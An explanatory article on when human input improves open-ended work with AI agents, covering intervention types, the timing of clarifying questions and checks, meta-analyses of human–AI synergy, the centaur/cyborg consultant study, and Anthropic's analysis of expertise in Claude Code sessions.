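# Where Human Judgement Adds Most in Open-Ended Work with AI

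## The points at which a person can enter the work

An open-ended task starts without a full specification of its goal, method or standard of success. Planning a product launch is one example, and most research is another. People now give such work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out a series of actions with little or no instruction between them. A person can still shape the result at many points, from wording the request to reviewing the final report. But attention is limited, and someone who follows every step closely may save little over doing the job alone. Researchers have therefore begun to measure at which of these points a person's involvement is worth the effort. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies studying their own products and should be read with that in mind.

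### One task from start to finish

Suppose a company's sales fell by 12% last quarter, and the sales manager asks an agent to find out why. The agent can read the order database and marketing records, and can send email.

The manager enters the work before the agent starts, by setting the goal and deciding what the report must contain to count as done. The request "Find out why sales fell" leaves both fairly open. She may want every cause ranked by size, or only the one that the company can act on next month, and she may or may not accept as an explanation a price rise that merely coincided with the fall. These are planning decisions, which are about what to do and what counts as done, while execution decisions are about how to do it, such as which tables to combine.

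The agent opens the database and finds two sales figures, one before returns and one after. It may now ask a clarifying question, which means it stops to get information or a decision it needs from the person. Later it drafts a survey for customers who no longer buy. Nobody can unsend a survey, so the company requires approval here, which is permission for a single proposed action before the agent carries it out.

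An intervention is any human input that changes what an agent does after it has started work. The manager's answer about returns is one, but she can also intervene without being asked. If she sees the agent pulling ten years of records for a question about one quarter and stops it, that is an interruption, which by itself carries no instruction. A correction tells the agent that a particular action, fact or output is wrong and what would be right, but leaves the plan in place. For example, she might explain that the March figure is low because the order system was down for four days, and that the invoices have the true number. A redirection changes the approach or the goal, and may discard most of the work done so far. If the agent has spent an hour on prices, the manager might tell it to look instead at the accounts of two large customers because she knows they merged in February.

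She might also call one of the merged customers herself, type up what she heard and give the job back to the agent. This is a takeover, in which the person carries out some steps in the agent's place and may then return control. Finally, she reads the finished report. When she checks it against criteria she could have stated in advance, such as whether the totals match the accounts, she is doing routine review. Her hunch about the merger came from years of dealing with these customers, and she would struggle to turn it into a rule. Expert supervision, in which someone follows and steers work in progress, draws on this kind of tacit knowledge.

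Real sessions mix these inputs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 500,000 completed turns. Anthropic's model Claude classified the reasons. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 7% of cases they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped because of vague or incomplete requests in 13% of cases and to ask for approval or confirmation in 11%. These figures measure how often people use each input in one product, mostly for programming, and not how valuable each input is.

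### Two ways to claim a gain

Measuring the value of an input requires a baseline. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, separates two easily confused comparisons. Human augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, while human–AI synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) expresses synergy in terms of probability, requiring the final answer to be right more often than either the AI's answer or the person's.

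A person and an AI agent working together can do better than the person alone but worse than the agent alone. Suppose a manager and an agent each try to explain 100 past sales puzzles whose causes later became clear. Working alone, the manager finds the right cause in 60 and the agent in 80. The manager then reviews the agent's answers and has the final say. She corrects 6 of its 20 errors but overturns 14 of its 80 correct answers, which leaves 72 right. That is 12 more than she got alone but 8 fewer than the agent got alone. A company that compared the pair only with the manager would keep the review, although it would get more right answers without it. As the agent improves, it becomes harder for the reviewer to raise the total, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overturn.

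Most experiments cannot show whether a person improves on what the AI does alone, because they don't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, and only 171 of them included such a test. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two did best alone (synergy).

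Augmentation is a reasonable test for someone deciding whether to use AI at all. To find where human judgement adds most, the comparison must also include the agent's own result. Open-ended work makes this harder because even an agent working "alone" got its goal from somebody. If the manager's contribution was to ask the right question, a synergy test that gives both sides the same question won't measure that contribution.

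### When to act, ask or wait

The decision theory behind timing is older than today's agents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked it out at Microsoft Research for LookOut, a program that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option a value for the case where the user has the goal and another for the case where the user does not. With $p$ as the probability of the goal, the expected utility of acting is

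$$EU(\text{act}) = p \cdot u(\text{act, goal}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, no goal}),$$

and the same sum gives the expected utility of asking and of waiting. The program picks the highest.

As an invented example, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not, waiting is worth 0.2 if the user wants it and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants it and 0.8 if not. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the program should wait when $p$ is below 22%, ask when it is between 22% and 89%, and act when it is higher. If the user is deep in other work and asking is worth 0.2 less in either case, the range for asking shrinks to between 44% and 67%. The program should therefore ask a busy person fewer questions and settle more of the doubtful cases itself, either by acting or by waiting. Horvitz also found that users took longer to accept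 scheduling help when the message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages.

When LookOut guessed wrong, the user had to close a window. An agent that guesses wrong about returns goes on to build charts and conclusions on the wrong figure, so the error does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. But an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search old records for a missing fact, ask a person for it, or get on with work that does not depend on it. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time she spends answering, and for delay. An agent with other work left can do better by asking sooner, because the reply may arrive while it is busy. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records hold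 the answer, and each search finds an existing answer half the time, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If the earlier searches fail, the chance falls to 17% for the second and 10% for the third. When several agents share one person, which question she should answer first depends on everything else in the queue.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's choice to agents built on language models and adds costs for privacy and for undoing mistakes. It keeps authorization separate from this weighing of costs and benefits, so the agent would still need the manager's approval for the customer survey, however useful the survey might be.

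How quickly an answer loses its value depends on what was missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from a task's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point during the run. They measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-use tasks, agents scored 0.40 if they never learned the missing goal, 0.78 if they learned it after 10% of the run, and 0.50 if they learned it after 30%. By 70%, the information made no difference. Supplying missing input data, such as an unnamed source, gave a smaller gain (0.46 at 10%, against 0.33 without it) that faded more slowly.

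The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. That does not fit the results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code-repair tasks, where agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a run scored 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it. Each of these goal figures is based on about 20 task-model pairs, so the evidence is stronger for answering early than for any exact deadline.

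### The expected gain of a check

The same reasoning applies when the person decides whether to look in on an agent. The expected gain of a check is the chance of a wrong turn, times the chance that the person notices it and improves on it, times the work saved, minus the cost of attention and of false alarms:

$$\text{gain} = p_{\text{wrong}} \times p_{\text{fix}} \times \text{hours saved} - \text{attention} - \text{false alarms}.$$

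Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The sales investigation has ten stages of one hour each, and there is a 30% chance that the agent sets off in the wrong direction at stage 3. Without a check, the final review always finds the error, and the agent redoes eight hours of work (stages 3 to 10). A six-minute check after stage 3 catches the error 80% of the time, and then the agent redoes one hour instead of eight, which saves seven. In 10% of the cases where the work is sound, the manager raises a false alarm that costs an hour. The net gain is

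$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times 7 - 0.1 - 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 1.68 - 0.1 - 0.07 = 1.51 \text{ hours}.$$

Put differently, the job takes 12.4 hours on average without the check and 10.89 with it. The check breaks even when $0.3 \times 7 \times p_{\text{fix}}$ equals 0.17, so it pays as long as the manager catches more than about 8% of wrong turns. A later check has less to save:

| Check after stage | Hours saved if caught | Net gain at 80% detection | Detection needed to break even |
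|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.51 hours | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.03 hours | 11% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.31 hours | 28% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.07 hours | 57% |

The table assumes that a check catches 80% of wrong turns at every stage, which favours the early check because a wrong direction often shows no sign at first. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, most of them built on models from 2025. The median run was 27 steps long. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign came around step 16. If the manager can spot only 20% of wrong turns after stage 3 but 80% after stage 5, the later check gains 1.03 hours and the early one 0.25.

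The 80% in the example may be far too high. Zhao and colleagues also gave an AI monitor the opening part of a run and had it judge whether the agent was already past recovery. The monitor identified 18.2% of the runs that were past recovery when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given its core requirements. At 28.8%, the gain in the example drops to about 0.43 hours. A manager who knows her customers could do much better than that monitor did on coding tasks. Still, the improvement from written requirements suggests that effort spent on the standard of success also helps later, when somebody checks the work against it.

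$p_{\text{fix}}$ depends on correcting an error as well as noticing it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, made a similar calculation using success rates instead of hours, subtracting runs derailed from runs rescued. Their checker was a small AI model that undid the agent's last action or added a warning. It separated failing runs from sound ones very well (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but it cut one agent's success on a question-answering test by about 26 percentage points. On simulated household tasks, in a trial where the agent failed 89% of the time, the interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and derailed about 56% of sound ones. The net effect was still slightly positive because so few runs were sound. Counting a false alarm as one lost hour, as in the example, assumes that the agent gets back on the right path afterwards.

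The example also assumes that everyone knows which stage is riskiest. If the 30% risk is spread evenly over the ten stages, the check after stage 3 gains only 0.31 hours, and the best place for a single check is after stage 5, where it gains 0.42. More checks would catch more errors but take more time. In a simple model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), where small errors accumulate at random, the number of checks needed to keep an agent close to its intended path grows in proportion to the length of the task. The eight lost hours are also an assumption. If the agent can reuse half of the work it did after stage 3, catching an error saves 3.5 hours and the check gains 0.67.

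The assumption that the final review catches every error is harder to defend. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from intermediate points of 47 failed runs to find where its chance of success had collapsed. Four AI judges read the transcripts and marked the first mistake, but only 7 of their 162 marks fell on the decisive step. A human annotator who read 30 of the failed runs without knowing the outcomes found no mistake in 7 of them. This is only one person reading code transcripts, but it is enough to doubt that a reviewer would catch every error. If the final review finds only half of the errors that reach it, the time saved by the early check falls to 0.55 hours, because fewer errors lead to rework. But the early check now also reduces the share of reports that go out with the wrong cause from 15% to 3%,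 so it looks less worthwhile when measured in hours even though it prevents more harm.

The calculation also treats all hours as equal. On that assumption, the check saves time overall as long as it takes the manager less than 1.6 hours, and it takes her only six minutes. But an agent's hour may be worth far less than hers. Once it is worth less than about 6% of her hour, the time the check saves is worth less than the time it takes, and the case for it has to rest on catching errors that the final review would have missed.

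## Whether adding a person improves the result

The sales example used invented numbers to work out whether the manager's check was worth making. Experiments can supply real numbers, at least for tasks that researchers can score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled more than a hundred such experiments. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone.

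### What 106 experiments found

The three researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed citations to and from the papers they kept. A paper qualified only if it reported scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together. The search produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many used several set-ups or several ways of scoring the same work.

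To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' $g$, which for synergy is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}},$$

with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Compared with people alone, people with AI gained 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). Compared with the better of the two, the combination lost on average, though not in every group:

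| Comparisons | Number | $g$ against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Results varied widely around these averages, and sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. A manager therefore can't tell from the overall average whether adding a person will improve the result in her own case.

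Whether adding a person helped depended heavily on who was stronger alone, the person or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still four points below the AI alone. People identifying birds from photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the AI. That skill strongly affected the results because in more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

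### Choosing among options and making something new

In this review, a decision task means choosing from a fixed set of options or giving a number, while a creation task calls for an open response, such as a text or an image. In the sales investigation, picking the most likely cause from a list of four would be a decision task, and writing the report would be a creation task.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that results were better on creation tasks because creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI. In most of the decision tasks, both produced a complete answer to the same question, so the person could add something only by choosing well between the two answers. A good picture, however, needs both an idea of what it should look like and a lot of routine detail, and many documents likewise combine real insight with standard passages. A person can supply the idea and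 leave the routine parts to the AI.

The evidence for an advantage on creation tasks is thin. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons (9%) involved such tasks, and several of these may come from the same experiment. The confidence interval for the gain on these tasks includes zero, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant.

Creation tasks may also have looked promising because the AI of the time was bad at them. On these tasks, the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by 0.52, which suggests that people were usually stronger than the AI. On decision tasks, it beat people alone by 0.65 and the AI alone by only 0.22, so there the AI was probably stronger. The researchers tested task type and relative strength separately, and combinations generally did better when the person was stronger. If the AI's weakness explains the advantage on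 creation tasks, that advantage should shrink as AI gets better at them.

The AI in these experiments is also old. All the experiments appeared before July 2023, and most tested systems that were not generative. In 65 of the comparisons, the researchers simulated the AI's output (the "Wizard of Oz" method) instead of using a working system.

### Generative AI gives a similar average

The loss has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, shares almost no studies with the earlier review. It found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by an average of 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52, from 54 experiments). Leaving out eight outliers reduces the loss to 0.20.

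In the earlier review, average synergy rose from −0.56 among studies published in 2020 to 0.11 among those from the first half of 2023, a possible sign of progress. The newer figure doesn't suggest that the rise continued, but the two sets of experiments differ too much to compare directly.

In the newer experiments, generative AI and people performed about equally well on creation tasks, but the AI did clearly better on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found better synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. They do not report better synergy for creation tasks in general, so the encouraging figure from the 34 older comparisons remains unconfirmed.

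The same three researchers ran the update, so it is not an independent replication. AI agents did most of the work, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different family of models, agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full reading. The update included only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of the AI systems it covers are probably well behind current ones.

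These averages can miss a loss of variety, because scoring each piece of work separately does not show how alike the pieces are. Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make ads for a think tank with either human partners or AI agents. The human–AI teams made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, while the all-human teams produced better images. The human–AI teams' ads were also more alike. Since the experiment compared two kinds of team, it shows how an AI partner changes people's work, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

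### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

All these averages combine everyone who worked with AI, but people given the same tool use it very differently. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes how 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a business problem with GPT-4. Each consultant received interview notes and financial data about a fictional company, recommended which of its three brands to invest in, and wrote a memo to the chief executive. Their scores depended on whether the recommendation was correct and how persuasive the memo was (Walsh, *3 ways to use AI*).

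Nobody told the consultants how to work with the AI. The researchers recorded nearly 5,000 interactions and sorted the consultants by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it. These roughly correspond to planning and execution decisions.

| | Person determines how | AI largely determines how |
|---|---|---|
| **Person selects what to do** | Centaurs (14%) | Cyborgs (60%) |
| **AI selects what to do** | Nobody | Self-automators (27%) |

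*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes three groups: centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators. Centaurs used the AI for narrow requests and did the analysis themselves. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then used the formula to work out the figure in a spreadsheet. Cyborgs used the AI at every stage, broke the problem into pieces, argued with its answers and had it redo the analysis with more data. Self-automators pasted in the material, and 44% of them accepted the output unchanged, while the rest made only superficial edits.

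No one let the AI choose the tasks and then did the work themselves. Candelon and colleagues take this to mean that professionals who give up control over what to do also tend to give up control over how to do it.

Centaurs made the most accurate recommendations. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' memos, and the self-automators' memos were less persuasive. The cyborgs' lower accuracy is more surprising, because many of them asked GPT-4 to check its own work, as guides to AI recommend. GPT-4 sometimes confidently defended a wrong answer, and they believed it.

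The researchers also concluded that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business domain, cyborgs learned how to work with AI, and self-automators did neither. Candelon and colleagues add that cyborgs maintained what they knew of the domain, while Walsh reports that they gained little domain knowledge. Neither account describes a test of skill before and after the task. Asking for a formula suggests that someone may have learned it, but doesn't show how much they learned or whether they remembered it a month later.

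The choice of task matters even more for interpreting the accuracy result. The 244 consultants were part of a 758-person experiment that Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran in May and June 2023 and later published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The researchers chose the brand problem because it lay just outside what GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with access to the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it, so the AI didn't even produce augmentation in this case.

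A problem that GPT-4 tends to get wrong will favour the people who rely on it least. On a problem the AI usually solves, self-automators might well have been the most accurate group, and the centaurs' spreadsheets would have added mistakes. The study is good evidence that keeping control of the analysis protects people from an AI's errors, but it can't show that this is the best way to work when errors are rare, and models have improved a great deal since 2023.

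The groups were also self-selected. Perhaps stronger analysts preferred to work as centaurs, or perhaps people who saw the answer early had less reason to consult the AI. Here is an invented case in which the working style has no effect at all. Strong analysts are right 80% of the time and others 50%, however they use the AI. If 60% of centaurs but only 20% of self-automators are strong analysts, the two groups score

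$$0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 50 = 68\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 80 + 0.8 \times 50 = 56\%.$$

The gap is 12 points, and telling the self-automators to work like centaurs would close none of it. The centaur group was also small, with about 34 people. To find out what each style contributes, researchers would have to assign people to styles at random, preferably on several tasks that differ in how well the AI does alone.

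### The case that most people now lower quality

In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the evidence than the researchers do. He argues that once AI passes the average person at a task, most people who interfere make the result worse, including competent professionals. A few exceptional people can still improve it. He calls the range in between the "Trough of Mediocrity" and expects most of the workforce to fall into it on many tasks. He says his own help may soon make an AI's video worse, while Steven Spielberg could keep improving one for longer.

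Nielsen's most striking cases come from medicine. In a 2024 trial, doctors scored about 76% on difficult diagnoses with or without a chatbot's help, while the chatbot alone scored over 92%. He also cites HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of medical answers, where doctors could improve on GPT-4o's answers but, a few months later, could not improve on GPT-4.1's. He adds that if an AI can give an instant, almost free answer that is right 95% of the time, few organisations will pay for half an hour of expert time to reach 96%.

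The 2024 review offers him some further support. People working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and the average loss was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Ordinary expertise, at least, did not remove the loss.

Simple arithmetic shows why a competent reviewer can become a liability without getting any worse. Let $a$ be the share of answers that the AI gets right, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $s$ the share of its correct answers that she spoils. She raises the total only if

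$$(1-a)\,c > a\,s, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{c}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A person who reviews the work of an AI that is right 80% of the time improves the result only if she is more than 4 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer. The ratio must exceed 19 if the AI is right 95% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. The sales manager who reviewed 100 past puzzles corrected 30% of the errors and spoiled 17.5% of the correct answers, a ratio of about 1.7. That would have been enough to help an agent that was right 60% of the time.

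This is a strong argument against giving people a veto by default. But it applies only to deciding whether to accept or replace an existing answer, which was also the person's role in nearly all the experiments behind the 2024 average. Such experiments don't measure how much a person can help by asking a better question.

Nielsen makes much the same distinction between agency, such as deciding which video to make, and judgement, by which he means choosing methods and evaluating quality along the way. He thinks the value of judgement is falling fast, while agency remains essential for now. His argument therefore leaves room for people who set the goal, although his title sounds like a conclusion about human involvement in general.

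In some of the experiments, people who were less accurate than the AI still improved the result. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the job between the person and the AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on particular features of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 93%. In another, an AI sorted images and passed on those it expected a person to classify better. People alone scored 67%, the AI alone 75%, and the combination 84%. In both cases, people improved the result because they contributed information or took over selected cases instead of reviewing everything.

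In the remaining experiment, the AI summarised a post and a person edited the summary. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those that people wrote from scratch (5.8). The person joined only after the AI had finished its draft, and working from that draft seems to have lowered the quality of the result.

Three experiments are too few to establish a rule. Their pooled gain is 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The link between divided work and synergy in *AutoAnalysis* is consistent with this pattern, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with divided work may also have had other features in common. The three cases do show that the same gap in ability can go with a loss or a gain depending on what the person does, which an average over all of them would hide.

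Average accuracy also counts every error equally. A radiologist who overturns several correct readings may still be worth having if she catches a missed tumour that would have killed a patient. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest weighting errors by how much harm they cause. If errors are equally harmful, though, the ratio above holds for anyone who only approves or replaces finished answers, and a reviewer who falls below it would improve the result by leaving the answers alone.

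## Deciding what to do: domain knowledge in 400,000 coding sessions

Few of those experiments tested what a person adds by deciding what the AI should work on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides data on such decisions in everyday use, from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and sessions succeeded more often when the person seemed to know the subject. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used one of its own models to make these measurements.

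### Who makes which decisions

In a session, the person types a request, Claude carries out a series of actions, and the person replies. A typical session had about four such rounds, and each request led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In 56% of sessions, the main activity was writing, fixing or testing code, or directing other agents. In the rest, people mainly ran software, explored or planned changes to existing systems, analysed data or wrote documents. Anthropic left out automated runs and sessions in other companies' programming tools, partly because it could not follow those from start to finish.

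Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, read the transcripts of what the person and Claude wrote and did, and sorted each session into categories that the researchers had defined. No researcher read the transcripts, to protect privacy. The model listed all the meaningful decisions in a session and separated planning decisions, which here included the choice of approach, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then credited each decision to the person or to Claude.

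Suppose the sales manager asks Claude Code for a script that totals last quarter's orders. She decides to leave out returns, cover only Europe and require that the total match the invoices, while Claude decides to group the orders by customer. She makes three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. Claude then picks the programming language, the tables, the commands and the way to combine the data, and she picks only the name of the output file, so she makes one of the five execution decisions, or 20%. Her session would be close to the average in the study, where people made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions.

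Claude took more actions per request when it made more of the decisions. It took about 8 in sessions where the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The 70% figure measures who makes the planning decisions, not how much those decisions are worth. The person nearly always makes at least one, because a session starts with their request. The share also counts a minor choice the same as one that shapes the whole project. Most importantly, the study doesn't compare people's decisions with what Claude would have chosen if it had set the goal itself. People may make most planning decisions because they make them better, or because they haven't tried handing them over.

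### How Anthropic measured expertise and success

Claude rated each person's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, using three signals: how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating applies to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles the accounts, and notices the unusual case that the script gets wrong.

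To measure success, the model first classified whether the person had achieved their goal fully, partly or not at all. Anthropic dropped the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal. The model then rated the evidence of success. Strong evidence included passing tests, a saved code change that matched the request, and the person explicitly confirming that the result was right. A session counted as a verified success if the model classified it as successful and found at least one piece of strong evidence.

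A separate rating measured evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and user complaints. Anthropic classed a session as troubled if this rating was above 3, and classed a troubled session as abandoned if it failed without producing a line of code.

| Outcome | Novice | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
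| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Only 33% of the sessions were verified successes, but most of the others at least partly succeeded, and many of those left no hard evidence either way. Verification also didn't cover what happened later, because Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code or whether it kept working.

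Claude also did more per request for people with higher ratings. A typical request in a novice session led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the month, the person's occupation and the family of Claude model, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to

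$$1.09^4 \approx 1.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.13^4 \approx 1.6,$$

compared with unadjusted ratios of 2.4 for actions and 5.3 for words.

### Coding background matters little, and so does mastery

Anthropic concludes that knowledge of the domain, rather than skill at coding, makes people effective with Claude Code. To test whether a coding background matters, it had the model infer each person's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary, without treating the coding itself as a clue. This worked for about 70% of sessions. In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. The rates of at least partial success were almost equal, at 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better.

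The five-point gap between occupations is much smaller than the gap of at least 13 points between novice and intermediate sessions. But the study never measured coding skill. Many scientists and financial analysts write code but would count as outside software. The expertise rating covers whatever knowledge the task calls for, which for a bug fix includes knowledge of the code. Anthropic's example of the expert level is a session in which the person shows deep knowledge of the codebase and its technical environment. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a person's occupation predicts success less well than their apparent command of the particular task.

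Verified success rises by no more than about five points between people with intermediate knowledge of the task and experts. Anthropic interprets this to mean that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit. That is plausible for many of these tasks. Someone with a reasonable understanding of sales data can say what the total should include and notice if it is ten times too high, and more years in the job may not improve the script.

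The measure of success may also hide much of what experts add. It records whether people achieved their own goals, so it doesn't capture the value of choosing a better goal. The study would count a report on the fall in sales as a success if its totals were correct and it satisfied the manager who requested it, even if it missed the merger of two large customers. The rate of at least partial success is already above 90% at the intermediate level, which leaves experts little room to do better on that measure. Some of what experts know may also be missing from the transcripts because they can't put it into words.

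Mistakes in the ratings could shrink the gap further. Suppose true experts reach verified success 40% of the time and true intermediates 28%, and the two groups are equally large. If the model puts 30% of each group in the other category, the rates it reports will be

$$0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 28 = 36.4\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 28 + 0.3 \times 40 = 31.6\%.$$

A true difference of 12 points would then look like a difference of about 5. These numbers are invented, but errors this large are easy to imagine because it is hard to tell an expert from a competent user by reading a few messages.

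The results give companies a better reason to avoid putting someone who doesn't know the subject in charge of an agent than to do without a specialist. A specialist's extra value may lie in picking the right problem or noticing a rare but serious mistake, neither of which the study measures.

### Recovering from trouble

The relative differences are larger when a session goes wrong. Experts were almost four times as likely as novices to turn a troubled session into a verified success, and novices abandoned such sessions about three times as often as everyone else. Anthropic suggests that part of the value of expertise is being able to steer the agent back in the right direction. In the earlier calculation, experts would have a higher $p_{\text{fix}}$, the chance that a person notices a wrong turn and improves on it.

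But the troubled sessions of novices and experts differ. Anthropic notes that experts hit trouble less often, and that the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubles from the bottom of the scale to the top. Experts may be getting stuck on hard problems and novices on routine ones. If so, the true difference in their ability to recover could be larger than the measured one, although the adjustment for task value should already account for some of this.

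The definition of trouble has the opposite effect. Pushback on Claude's output counts as evidence of failure, so an expert who spots a wrong figure and has Claude fix it may create a "troubled" session that was never likely to fail. A novice might miss the same error, and the session would not count as troubled. Experts' recovery rates would look better because their troubled sessions include more problems they had already found.

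Abandonment is also hard to interpret because the study counts each session separately. A person who closes a confused conversation and starts again with a clearer request may produce one abandoned session and one successful one. Starting over could be sensible, since it discards the earlier misunderstandings. The study's data don't distinguish this person from one who gave up on the task.

### Whether knowledge causes the success

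The main difficulty is that the same kind of model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. If a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the person more often, and the person's instructions may look confused in hindsight. Success could make people look expert even if their knowledge had no effect on the outcome.

A small bias in the model's ratings would be enough to produce a similar gap in success rates, even if knowledge made no difference. In an invented set of 1,000 sessions, everyone knows the same amount about the task, and 300 sessions reach verified success. The model rates the person as a novice in 5% of the successful sessions and 12% of the others. The novice group then contains 15 successes and 84 other sessions, a success rate of 15%. The remaining 901 sessions contain 285 successes, a rate of 32%. Those rates are close to the ones in the study.

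The small gap between intermediates and experts counts somewhat against this explanation. If a good outcome strongly raised the ratings, it should also push successful sessions from intermediate to expert and widen the gap between those groups. The bias could still be strong at the bottom of the scale, where a failed session with vague instructions would be easy to mistake for a novice's work.

The definitions of expertise and verified success also overlap, because expertise is judged partly by what a person asks Claude to verify, and a passing test counts as hard evidence of success. Someone who habitually asks for tests can score higher on both measures without getting better code. If novices and experts both succeeded in 60% of their sessions, but hard evidence existed for 25% of the novices' successes and 55% of the experts', their verified success rates would be 15% and 33%. This overlap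 can't explain the whole gap, because novices were also less likely to achieve at least partial success, which requires no hard evidence. But that looser measure depends entirely on the model's judgement of how the session went.

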